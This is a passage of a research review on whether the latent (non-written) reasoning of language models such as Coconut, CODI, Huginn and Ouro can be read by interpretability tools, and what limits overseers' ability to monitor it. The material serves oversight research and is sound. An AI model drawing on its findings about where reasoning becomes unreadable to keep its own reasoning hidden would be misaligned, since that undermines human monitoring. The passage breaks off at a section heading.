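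| Base model | Task | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GSM8k | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2 small | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 small | PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8k | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the latent reasoning models almost always gave their final answer before producing any latent vectors. Replacing each vector with the average at its position changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which fits Aswal and colleagues' deletion results on ProsQA.

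Yet Coconut solved 98.0 per cent of ProsQA problems on GPT-2 small, while a model trained only to answer directly solved 76.0 per cent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe traced the gap to training by building models with the three modes that Cywinski and colleagues had used (direct, written and latent). Their three-mode Coconut model on GPT-2 small solved 94.2 per cent of ProsQA problems in both latent and direct mode. Latent and direct accuracy never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points across both methods, both base models and both sets of puzzles.

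The same model scored only 88.2 per cent when it wrote out its steps. So the puzzles may not require written steps, even though the models trained to write them needed up to 98 per cent of theirs. A model that has always written its reasoning before answering may do badly without it simply because it was never trained to answer directly.

PrOntoQA also has a shortcut. Wherever a chain of categories branches, the correct branch leads to more categories, and the question mentions it more often. A model could therefore solve every problem by counting words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that their models do this, but the shortcut makes PrOntoQA a poor test of reasoning. They tried to recover reasoning from latent vectors only on arithmetic, where the models needed the vectors.

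### Longer problems leave fewer steps to find

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan used an artificial task in which every step depends on the one before. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and repeatedly multiplies and adds one:

s₁ = x₁, then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With the numbers 6, 9 and 4, the first update gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which becomes 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. This is a two-hop problem, because it takes two updates, and it has one intermediate value, the 5.

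The researchers trained a tiny CODI model with three layers and six latent vectors, and examined it with the logit lens, linear probes, attention maps and activation patching. On two-hop problems, the logit lens gave the intermediate value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six latent positions, and the probes recovered it almost perfectly. The attention maps suggested that the last input, the 4, takes a separate route straight to the answer position. Patching confirmed this. When they corrupted the last input, restoring the latent vectors corrected none of the answers, but restoring the hidden state at the answer position after the second layer corrected all of them.

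A further experiment tested whether the model uses what the vectors hold. The researchers paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate values, then copied the hidden state at one latent position from one problem into the other. At the first latent position, this changed the answer to the other problem's answer in 80 per cent of cases. At the fifth it did so in 0.5 per cent, and at the sixth it never did. So the 5 is easy to read in the last two vectors, but the model barely uses those vectors.

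On three-hop problems, the tools could decode both intermediate values in most training runs. With four or more hops, they reliably found only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. This was still true at 31 hops, and giving the model up to 20 latent vectors or seven layers didn't make the earlier values reliably decodable.

### Why the early steps disappear

Liang and Pan attribute the missing steps to updates that lose information about earlier values. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31 (mod 50), so after that update it no longer matters which of the two the model had. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values like this because they share a factor with 50. A model therefore often needs only a rough summary of the early inputs and an exact calculation for the last few. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier merges values, so every earlier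 value continues to matter.

When models were trained on sequences of up to 32 numbers, CODI's accuracy averaged 44.0 per cent with modulus 50 and 8.7 per cent with modulus 41, while a model that wrote out its steps got 100 per cent with both. With modulus 41, even the last intermediate value disappeared from the latent vectors.

Modulus 46 is a useful check because it isn't prime, yet CODI still scored only 16.7 per cent. Since 46 is 2 × 23, nearly all the multipliers that merge values are even, and an even multiplier discards only whether the previous value was odd or even. Of the 45 multipliers, only 23 discards everything else. The answer therefore depends on earlier values almost as much as it would with a prime modulus, which supports the explanation.

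The two researchers then replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables. The model starts from one of 50 states and follows a sequence of instructions. Each instruction names one of eight fixed tables, which gives the next state. Some tables map different states to the same next state, while others keep all states distinct. The results below show which intermediate states could be decoded.

| Task | 2–3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 7 and 9 hops |
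|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, modulus 50 | all | last one or two | last one or two | last one or two |
| Tables, all merge states | all | all | all | last |
| Tables, some merge states | all | all | last | last |
| Tables, none merge states | all | all | none | none |

At five hops, the tools found every intermediate state, only the last one, or none, depending on the lookup tables, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine readability. The lookup task also shows that latent vectors can hold readable intermediate results when the task isn't arithmetic. But each state is a single token from a known list, with one correct value at each step, so the task shares most of the features that make arithmetic easy to check.

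When updates merge values, the model may never compute the early steps separately. Otherwise, it usually gets long problems wrong, so there may be little successful reasoning to find. These results therefore don't show that the model encodes its early steps in a form nobody can read. Still, an overseer who can read only the last intermediate value won't know how the model reached it. The readability of that value also depends on training with written solutions. When Liang and Pan removed both CODI's teacher objective and the loss term that aligns the student with the teacher, the value was no longer reliably decodable.

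### What a reader would have to recover without numbers

Suppose a model has to answer this question: "Priya is allergic to nuts. The café has a brownie made with almond flour and a lemon tart made without nuts. Which should she order?" A written solution might say that almond flour contains nuts, so the brownie is unsafe for Priya and she should order the tart.

If the logit lens showed "nuts", "brownie" and "unsafe" in a latent vector, the model might have concluded that the brownie is unsafe because it contains nuts. Or it might have copied "nuts" and "brownie" from the question and associated "allergic" with "unsafe", without inferring that the nuts make the brownie unsafe. A reader couldn't tell which happened from the ranked list of words alone, because it doesn't show how the words are related.

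Arithmetic has this problem too, but it is manageable there. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the latent vectors rarely showed operators such as plus and times, so their forward-chaining method tries all four arithmetic operators. They list six requirements that a task must meet for the method to work. The medals problem, in which Izzy has 5 fewer medals than Ali's 22, meets all six, but the café problem does not fully meet any of them.

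| Requirement | Medals problem | Café problem |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning divides into steps | 17, then 39, then 390 | The model might judge both cakes at once |
| Each step has one exact result | 22 − 5 can only be 17 | "Unsafe", "risky" and "avoid" would all do |
| There is a short list of possible operations | Four | Any relation between people, foods and ingredients |
| Inputs and results are single tokens | Yes | No token means "this brownie is unsafe for Priya" |
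| Each step uses something from the question | 22, 5 and 10 | Almond flour does, but the link from almonds to nuts is general knowledge |
| Values are easy to tell apart | 17 and 39 differ | Several steps might all produce "safe" or "unsafe" |

Editing the question is also a weaker test here. If someone changes almond flour to wheat flour, "unsafe" should fade, but it might fade just as much in a model that only associates almonds with allergies. Checking the final answer doesn't help much either, because with only two cakes to choose from, a wrong account of the reasoning will often predict the right cake.

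With labelled examples, researchers could train a probe to detect whether the model considers the brownie unsafe. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) found that probes can detect one broad property of the reasoning in a small Coconut model trained on social scenarios, though this is much less than recovering the reasoning.

### Latent reasoning on general questions

Only a handful of studies examine latent vectors on broader material, and in most of them the vectors hardly affect the answers.

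Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. They swapped the reasoning between questions. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy by between 19 and 50 percentage points, while swapping latent vectors lowered it by at most 3.4 points and raised it slightly in two of the models. The latent swaps still changed between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers, so the vectors had some influence.

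Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent vectors act as placeholders, but their training set-up could explain this result. They taught the models to use latent vectors on PrOntoQA, where Coconut doesn't need them, so the models could learn the task without relying on the vectors. They then tested the models on MMLU. Because the experiment tested narrowly trained models on broad questions, we still don't know what broad training would do.

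A few other studies include commonsense questions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses CommonsenseQA with models of up to four billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues use StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge. But Cywinski and colleagues found no benefit from latent vectors on CommonsenseQA, so researchers would have to show that a model needs its vectors on such questions before trying to interpret the vectors.

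Developers have also extended latent reasoning to programming. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) reports that its models solve more coding problems than models that write out their reasoning. Coding problems would be good for studying whether the steps are readable, because anyone can run the finished program, although a working program doesn't show how the model planned it.

### Latent reasoning about images

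The largest group of studies is on models that take in both images and text. The latent vectors in these models are supposed to work like mental pictures. During training, the model sees a helper image, such as a close-up of the relevant part of a photo, and learns to produce latent vectors that match an encoding of it.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such models on two sets of questions about images. They replaced the latent vectors with zeros, random noise or the encoding of part of an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every model and both sets of questions, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal. One is enough to show that the model didn't need the original vectors, because none of the changes gave it useful information in their place.

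The team blames the training data, in which the close-up adds nothing to the photo the model can already see, so the model doesn't need it. To test this, they blacked out the relevant part of each photo and retrained one of the models, LanteRn. It answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly with latent vectors made from the correct close-up, and between 59 and 61 per cent with uninformative vectors. The model had learned to use the vectors once they contained information it couldn't get from the photo.

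LanteRn was much worse at producing useful latent vectors than at using them. On puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, it scored 86 per cent when given the correct vectors but only 33 per cent with its own, and guessing would score 25 per cent. A reader who studied the model's own vectors would find little of value in them, even if the reading tools worked well, because the vectors themselves were poor.

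*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the latent vectors that three models produced for different images and questions, and found them nearly identical. Making all the latent vectors identical in one of the models, Monet, changed its accuracy on three general tests by no more than one point.

They also tried to find out what Monet's vectors contained. They gave the model the vectors without the image and asked 30 multiple-choice questions about the part of the image the vectors were meant to represent. Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question text alone, though it got 77 per cent right when it had the image. This is one of the few direct attempts to read latent vectors in a broadly trained model, but 30 questions is a small test, and Monet may have had no practice at answering from its vectors without an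 image.

Some of the benefit of latent visual reasoning doesn't come from the latent vectors. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports that, in several settings, removing the vectors and keeping only the markers that open and close latent mode preserved 78 to 100 per cent of the gain.

*UniVLR* (2026) is the main exception. Setting its model's latent vectors to zero lowered accuracy on one test of high-resolution images from 58.8 to 53.2 per cent. Zeros might only have disrupted the model, but a milder change, replacing the later vectors with copies of the first, lowered accuracy on a related test from 78.8 to 73.0 per cent. The vectors therefore seem to matter somewhat. They also lie much closer to the model's representations of images than to its representations of text, so a tool that translates hidden states into words may work poorly on them. But their location doesn't show what any of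 them represents.

Another way to make such models understandable is to have them write an explanation. *Mull-Tokens* (2025) describes latent vectors that can be used for both images and text. People can't decode these vectors directly, but the model can write a rationale after producing them. The rationale might be useful, but it isn't guaranteed to describe what the vectors contributed.

Researchers don't yet appear to have recovered the steps of a non-numerical argument from latent vectors that a broadly trained model needs. The failures so far mostly show that models don't use their latent vectors. That is evidence against latent reasoning as a technique, but little evidence about how hard it would be to read if it worked.

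### Breadth, difficulty and length

A model trained on broader tasks will usually also have to solve longer and harder problems, and either length or difficulty could reduce readability on its own. Length already does so within school arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered 99 per cent of solutions to two-step problems from Coconut on GPT-2 small, but only 38 per cent of solutions to five-step ones. The same model solved both, so a difference in training can't explain the drop. Recovery also fell with length in CODI.

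Harder problems can make latent reasoning either easier or harder to read. A model doesn't need its latent vectors when a problem is too easy, as with the logic puzzles. A harder problem can require them, which gives researchers something to read. If the problem is too hard for the model, the readable steps disappear along with the correct answers, as they did with the prime modulus. Readability might therefore be highest at moderate difficulty, so comparing one model on easy arithmetic and hard planning wouldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of breadth.

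There is almost no evidence on how the breadth of training tasks affects readability. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a separate model for each task, and Liang and Pan trained on one artificial task at a time. Cywinski and colleagues mixed arithmetic with commonsense questions but had no matching model trained on arithmetic alone. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would need to train both kinds of model, check that they depend on their latent vectors to a similar degree, and then compare how readable those vectors are on the same arithmetic problems.

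## Does it matter how a model learned to reason in latent states?

Yes, training affects at least how early in a computation a tool can read the result. When researchers trained pairs of small looped models of the same size on the same data, stored facts became readable much earlier in the models whose training scored every loop. No test of the intermediate steps in longer reasoning is as well controlled, and most of the evidence there comes from models that differ in many ways at once.

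CODI and Coconut learn latent reasoning from worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expected the logit lens to do worse on models that learn it during pretraining. Huginn and Ouro learned to loop while training on general text, so they are good tests of both this prediction and the effect of broader training. If latent states are readable only after training on worked solutions or on a narrow task, these two models should be close to unreadable.

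### Looking for steps in Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn short sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to give only the answer, and ran it for 16 loops. They read its states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes a state s through Huginn's coda C:

- logit lens: W · norm(s)
- coda lens: W · norm(C(norm(s)))

where W is the output matrix and norm rescales a vector to a standard size.

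The two lenses decoded the same states differently. After the last of the four looped layers, the logit lens gave words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first looped layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the last looped layer has an unusual format because its output goes both to the coda and to the next loop. Someone who tried only one lens at one layer could easily have concluded that Huginn's states hold nothing readable.

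To look for separate steps, the team picked 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 in 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn worked through the sum in order, the 6 should rise in the ranking before the 7. Instead, both results rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead, although the intermediate result overtook it at around the sixth loop in most examples. Lu and colleagues see little evidence here of a latent chain of thought, but they add that their tools might miss one that is subtler or more spread out.

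This was a narrow test. A model may be able to do a two-step sum with single digits in one loop, in which case the steps have no order to find. Huginn is also bad at arithmetic when it doesn't write out its steps, and got 19 per cent of the short sums right. On GSM8K, going from 4 to 32 loops raised its accuracy from 3.1 to 4.9 per cent, while letting it write out its steps raised it to at least 24.9 per cent. The steps may be missing because the model isn't doing much latent reasoning, as with the logic puzzles that Coconut solves without its latent vectors.

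Two other projects reported more encouraging results with the coda lens. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, from a 30-hour research sprint, follows Huginn as it calculates 732 + 359 = 1091. The top candidate for the third digit was 0 until the 23rd loop, when it changed to the correct 9. In *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), the correct digit rose steadily in the ranking when Huginn got a one-digit problem right and fluctuated when it got one wrong. Both projects show an answer forming, but neither recovers the steps that lead to it.

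### How the Jacobian lens works

Both of the lenses that Lu and colleagues used assume that a state partway through the computation is already in a format that the end of the model can decode. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for ordinary transformers in 2026, estimates what the layers in between would do to the state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, define it for a layer v and a later target layer t as

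Jᵥ = E[∂hₜ / ∂hᵥ]

and the readout is then W Jᵥ hᵥ.

The term in brackets is a table showing how much each number in the later state hₜ changes when one number in the earlier state hᵥ changes slightly. The E is an average, which Wang and Reid took over 1,000 passages of text. If the layers between v and t only rotated the vector, the logit lens would show gibberish at v, but Jᵥ would equal that rotation, so applying it would give the same readout as at t. Real layers treat different inputs differently, and the average keeps only the effects that are consistent across inputs.

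This translation comes from the model's own response to small changes, unlike the one in a tuned lens. It also works in reverse. If u is the output vector for the word "Italy", then Jᵥᵀu is the direction at layer v that pushes the model towards "Italy". Researchers can remove that direction, or swap it for the one for "France", and see whether the answer changes.

A serious limitation of the lens is that it could miss a subtotal the model has stored but isn't using yet, because anything that isn't currently influencing the target contributes nothing to Jᵥ. Like the logit lens, it can only identify single tokens.

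Gurnee and colleagues found a band of middle layers in an ordinary transformer where these readouts make sense and the edits change answers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports similar concepts in Mamba models, which carry a running memory from token to token. Wang and Reid applied the lens to Ouro-2.6B, to Huginn with 16 loops, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers.

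### "Italy" in Ouro's second loop

Wang and Reid first used Ouro's final state as the target for every lens, and the readouts for the first three loops were punctuation. When they fitted a separate lens for each loop, with the end of that loop as its target, the same states gave sensible words. The punctuation would have looked like evidence of opaque reasoning, but the choice of target caused it.

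Their main example is the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To answer it, a model has to work out that the country is Italy, which the prompt doesn't name. In the middle layers of Ouro's first loop, the lens gives "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second loop it gives "Italy", which remains in the third and fourth. For an easier question, about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" is the top word by the end of the first loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears at the end of the second loop, but the answer doesn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

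So a model that learned from general text has an intermediate step that people can name, and that step appears in the right order. The evidence comes from only a handful of short prompts, each involving a concept that a single token can express. It is still the clearest counterexample to the idea that latent reasoning is readable only when a model is taught with written reasoning or trained on a narrow task.

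Wang and Reid then tested whether the lens could follow "Italy" from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third. Both states contain the concept, but the signal arrived at about a tenth of its expected strength and no longer stood out from unrelated concepts, while the state as a whole kept 27 to 46 per cent of its magnitude. Distance alone doesn't explain the loss, because in Qwen a concept survived across 39 layers.

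They attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which scores every loop. Ouro therefore has to turn its working state into something close to a word at the end of each loop, and the next loop has to turn it back. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found other evidence of this in Ouro-1.4B. The logit lens becomes less accurate early in each later loop, then recovers by the end of that loop.

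Wang and Reid's claim that the content is "destroyed" at the boundary holds only for what a linear map can follow. "Italy" appears again in Ouro's third loop, so either the information crosses the boundary in another form or the model computes it again.

Their edits suggest that Ouro does rebuild a lot. They swapped one intermediate concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38 per cent of 192 trials when they made the swap in loops 2 to 4, close to the 42 per cent they got on Qwen, and in 21 per cent when they made it in loop 2 alone. When the loop 2 swap failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th as the original answer returned to the top.

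Deleting a concept's direction in only the second loop changed none of the 42 answers. Deleting the ten directions that best described the state left only 6 of the 42 correct, while deleting ten random directions did little damage. The second loop's content therefore does matter, although the first experiment alone could have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Huginn's window of two loops

In Huginn, a lens works only in the one or two loops before its target. For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", a lens aimed at the fourth loop finds "Tokyo" in the second and third. Lenses aimed at the eighth, twelfth and sixteenth loops find it just before those loops. Together, the lenses show that the answer is present from the second loop onwards, which no single lens can show.

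The answer stays there because Huginn keeps recalculating it. Huginn receives the embedded text again at every loop, and when Wang and Reid removed this input at the eighth loop, the median rank of the correct answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and soon reached chance level. When they replaced the text with a different question partway through, the output changed to the new question's answer in all 30 cases, even when they replaced it at the twelfth loop. Reading Huginn's state therefore shows what it computed in the last couple of loops, not information stored over many loops.

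These results improve on Lu and colleagues' picture but don't overturn it. "Tokyo" is the final answer, whereas "Italy" in Ouro is an intermediate step. Huginn does show "French" by the third loop for a question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower. But when Wang and Reid asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, "Italy" and related words hardly appeared at any depth, and Huginn wrongly answered with the euro. Because the answer was wrong, it is more likely that Huginn failed to identify the country than that it did so in a form the researchers couldn't read.

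The table compares the three models. The two logit lens rows show how often the top word matched the token the model went on to produce. All figures below the first two rows are percentages.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers run per token | 192 | 68 | 64 |
| Training scores each loop | Yes | No | No loops |
| Logit lens, middle of the computation | 1–7 | 15–25 | Up to 9 |
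| Logit lens, end of each loop | 64–71 | 15–25 | No loops |
| Answers redirected by swapping a concept | 38 | 13 | 42 |
| Answers kept after deleting a concept | 71 | 61 | 72 |

Ouro's states are easy to decode only where training made them so, while Huginn's are weakly decodable everywhere. Wang and Reid think Huginn's are like this because its training varied the number of loops, so a state at almost any depth might have been the one passed to the output. Huginn's low score for swapping concepts is partly due to its limited ability, since it got only 44 per cent of those questions right before anyone edited its states.

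Interpreting a looped model can also take less effort than its depth suggests. Lenses fitted separately for Huginn's eighth and twelfth loops were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991), so researchers can fit one and reuse it. Blayney and colleagues found that in most of the models they studied, each loop goes through the same stages as a whole ordinary transformer, first mixing information between tokens and later refining the prediction of the next word. Much of what researchers know about ordinary models may therefore apply to looped ones. Huginn is the exception, because Blayney and colleagues know of no ordinary model with similar mixing stages.

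### Training with and without a score for every loop

Ouro and Huginn differ in so many ways that Wang and Reid can't prove that scoring every loop causes the differences in readability. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, come much closer. They trained small looped models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people, then measured how well a tuned lens could recover facts such as a person's birthplace after each loop. Their measure is

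M = log₂ K − cross-entropy

where K is the number of possible values and the cross-entropy is the lens's average error in bits. With 200 cities, log₂ K is 7.64. If the lens always gave the right city a probability of one half, its error would be 1 bit and M would be 6.64. An M of zero is no better than guessing.

They trained eight pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same data and layers, but training scored only the last loop of one and every loop of the other. After the first loop, M averaged over five kinds of fact was between −0.6 and 5.3 bits in the models scored only on the last loop, and about 8.9 bits, almost the maximum, in the models scored on every loop. Scoring every loop made the facts readable earlier, but by the last loop the two models in each pair were within 0.011 bits of each other.

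This is the strongest evidence that the training signal affects readability, but two things complicate it. Each loop in the second kind of model also had its own small adjustment before the output layer, so the method of reading changed along with the training. The experiment also measures how soon the model retrieves an answer. If the answer is complete after one loop, the remaining loops add little, and the model is easy to read partly because it does less latent reasoning.

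Massoli and colleagues also varied how many people a model had to remember facts about. In models with eight loops that were scored only at the end, nearly all the facts were readable after 3.9 loops with 20,000 people, 5.5 with 50,000 and 6.7 with 100,000. Facts therefore became readable later when a model had more to remember, but just as completely. This is limited evidence about broader training, because the models learned more facts of one kind rather than more kinds of task.

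Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, point out a limit to what scoring every loop can do. Many models normalise a state before they decode it, so doubling the length of the vector leaves the prediction unchanged:

norm(2h) = norm(h)

The score can't directly penalise a change in the vector's length, but the next loop still receives the longer vector. In their 44-million-parameter models, the average length grew to about 39,000 when every loop was scored through a normalised output, but stayed at 44 when the output depended on length. With the normalised output, later loops barely changed the prediction because each one added a small step to a very long vector.

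When Sharma and Vu reset the length to its value after the first loop, the models' error hardly changed, so the length carried almost no useful information. Ouro also normalises its state between loops, so it doesn't have this fault. But scoring each loop makes a state readable only in the respects that affect the score. A model could keep other information in directions that the output layer ignores.

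### Intermediate steps without a written teacher

Cywinski and colleagues suspected that a model rewarded only for right answers might develop alien representations. The second half of Massoli and colleagues' study tests a similar situation on a small scale, using looped models that Kohli and colleagues trained to follow chains of facts stored in their weights, such as from one entity to a second and then a third. The question names only the starting entity and the relations to follow. Training scores only the final entity, so it doesn't specify what the model should represent at the intermediate steps.

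Linear probes nonetheless found the intermediate entities in the order of the chain. In ten-step problems, the researchers then replaced the part of a state that identifies the current entity with the same part from another problem. When they did this between the second and fifth loops, the model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. When the replacement came from a problem that had reached the same entity by a different route, the model still gave its original answer more than 99.5 per cent of the time. The state therefore holds the entity in a form that doesn't depend on how the model reached it.

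This is one of the best results for any latent reasoner because the model uses what the probes find, but the case is unusually favourable. Each step is a single token from a vocabulary of 217, and the models were trained in stages on progressively longer chains. An intermediate entity in a long chain could be the final answer to a shorter one, so the model had practice outputting it.

Latent states can be harder to decode when the task discards information. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), looped models repeatedly look up a new state in a table, much like the CODI models that Liang and Pan studied. When half the tables merged different states, the model could still get the right answer even though many of the correct intermediate states, especially the early ones, were hard to decode. The states were readable throughout on tasks that were easier or had no shortcuts. Liang and Pan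 had found that CODI's early steps vanish when the updates lose information. Similar gaps in two very different designs suggest that the task causes some of the problems people blame on the architecture or the training.

### Two sizes of Ouro

Ouro is the best available test of size among looped models because the same developers made it in two sizes. Both versions use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48, so comparing them tests the effect of depth.

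Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined both sizes of Ouro and six other looped models. They count a token as settled if the last changes to its state are less than a quarter as large as the first. In Ouro-2.6B, 93 to 96 per cent of tokens settled. In Ouro-1.4B, only 10 to 19 per cent did, although further training on reasoning raised this to between 40 and 62 per cent. In the models that receive the text again at every loop, including Huginn, at least 98 per cent of tokens settled.

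Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn and two other models approach a fixed cycle of states while Ouro keeps drifting, and they linked the difference to design. Ouro-1.4B was the only Ouro model in their main experiments. The later comparison suggests that size also matters, with the larger model being more orderly. Orderly states are not necessarily readable, but they should make a tool fitted at one loop more likely to work at the next. Blayney and colleagues also found that in a model that drifts, the stages of processing change once it runs for many more loops than in training, so an overseer's tools could stop working if someone ran it for that long.

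Olszowiec and colleagues also recorded when each token's top prediction stopped changing. In six of the eight models, including both sizes of Ouro, 76 to 89 per cent of answer tokens were final after a single loop. Huginn was much slower, with 33 per cent final after one loop and 90 per cent only after 8 to 11. In the other models, later loops mostly increase confidence in a token that was already the top prediction.

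These figures barely changed on harder maths problems, which seems to conflict with Wang and Reid's finding that Ouro needs more loops for harder questions. Both could be true if most tokens in any answer are easy, such as "the" or a number copied from the question, because an average over all tokens would hide the few where the model has to work something out. If so, overseers need to find those few tokens before they start reading.

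### Latent reasoners trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers do not appear to have recovered the reasoning of any language model that learned to reason in latent vectors through reinforcement learning alone. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, trained models that fit this description or come close. The models have up to eight billion parameters and reason in hundreds of latent vectors, and their training reward was based only on the final answer. Each vector is a weighted mixture of word embeddings, as in Soft Thinking, with random noise added. The noise slightly varies the model's reasoning, so that training can reinforce the variations that lead to correct answers.

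Their analysis covers how spread out the models' predictions are, which reveals little about the content of the reasoning. But after training with mixtures, the models did best when they wrote out their reasoning in ordinary words, which suggests that they hadn't drifted far from language. This is hardly surprising, because they could already write solutions before this training and every latent vector was built from word embeddings. Cywinski and colleagues were worried about a different case.

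Newer methods give training more control over the vectors. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) describes one that samples several latent thoughts for a question, then several answers from each thought. If three of four answers from one thought are right, but only one of four from another, training favours the first thought. The reward does not favour thoughts that people can read.

Reinforcement learning may also leave a model's latent vectors as unimportant as they were before. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to play chess, first with written explanations, then with latent vectors in their place, and finally with a reward that depended on making legal moves. The last stage raised the share of legal moves from 48 to 61 per cent. But replacing the latent vectors with one fixed vector, or with noise, made no measurable difference before or after that stage, and removing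 them reduced performance only slightly. The improvement was in the model's weights, and there is no sign that the vectors held reasoning about the board position.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) comes closest to reading a latent reasoner shaped by reinforcement learning. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B whose final training rewarded the sequence of states across loops. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's written reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Given one answer that would turn out right and one wrong, the probe ranked them correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the model's confidence in its own words. Some of this accuracy came from recognising hard questions. When both answers were to the same question, the probe still picked the right one 74 per cent of the time, though there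 were only 73 such pairs.

A language model that read the same 48 tokens of text did about as well, so the text itself contained much of the signal. Kirin also found no evidence that the model being studied uses this signal. Even if it did, knowing that an answer will probably be wrong doesn't explain how the model reached it.

A second experiment, in which probes ranked finished answers by quality, is more relevant here. In Ouro-RLTT, a probe on an early layer chose the best answer 40 per cent of the time in the first loop, 56 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third, compared with 28 per cent by chance. The same rise appeared in the other three versions of Ouro that Kirin tested, including the 1.4-billion-parameter one, and a probe trained on one version worked on other versions without retraining. Reinforcement learning on top of an existing model doesn't seem to have changed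 the format of this signal. We can't infer much from this about a model that learns its latent reasoning from rewards in the first place.

### Can training, size and breadth be told apart?

The effect of size can be separated from the effects of other differences between models only in part. Almost every comparison of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters changes several things at once. Huginn is larger than Ouro-2.6B, and its states are harder to decode at the end of a loop, as expected if larger models are harder to interpret. But Huginn also learned from about a tenth as much text, loops over 4 layers instead of 48, receives the question again at every loop, and had no score for each loop. Any of these differences could also explain why its states are harder to decode.

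Adding Qwen3.6-27B makes the trend look stronger but not more convincing. Wang and Reid asked the three models to keep lists of 20 words in mind and counted how many the Jacobian lens could find. The averages fell as size increased, from 2.4 for Ouro to 1.8 for Huginn and 0.7 for Qwen. Scoring the same states differently gave 4.9, 3.6 and 2.0. Wang and Reid conclude that the counts measure what the lens can detect, which excludes words a model is holding but not using, and that the order follows how close each model's middle states are to words. Qwen is an ordinary transformer that wasn't trained to bring its middle states closer to words.

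Comparing the two versions of Ouro is a fairer test of the effect of size, and it gives no sign that the larger one is harder to interpret. But the larger version is less than twice the size of the smaller, and nobody has compared how well their intermediate steps can be recovered. Massoli and colleagues isolate the effect of the training signal much better, but they use models far smaller than either version of Ouro and test facts that take one step to retrieve.

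We can't isolate the effect of broad training, because Ouro and Huginn were both trained on general text and neither has a version trained only on arithmetic. The "Italy" result shows that broad training doesn't always make latent reasoning unreadable, but the same model might have been easier to read if its developers had trained it on less varied material.

On present evidence, how a model learned is a better guide than its size to where its states can be read. This weakly favours the rival explanation, but it doesn't remove the worry about future models. Developers chose Ouro's training to make every loop produce a usable prediction, and readable states were a by-product. If developers find that another method gives better answers, models of any size could lose those readable states.

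## Can better tools or model designs offset the difficulty?

Better tools and model designs can offset some of the difficulty, and so far changes to the models have helped more than changes to the tools. Cywinski and colleagues limited their warning to current techniques, so better ones might still work. The newer tools tried on CODI have mostly been disappointing. But a Google DeepMind team found that the intermediate vectors of DiffusionGemma, a broadly trained model with 26 billion parameters, were largely readable, probably because its design builds those vectors out of words.

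### Lenses trained on latent vectors

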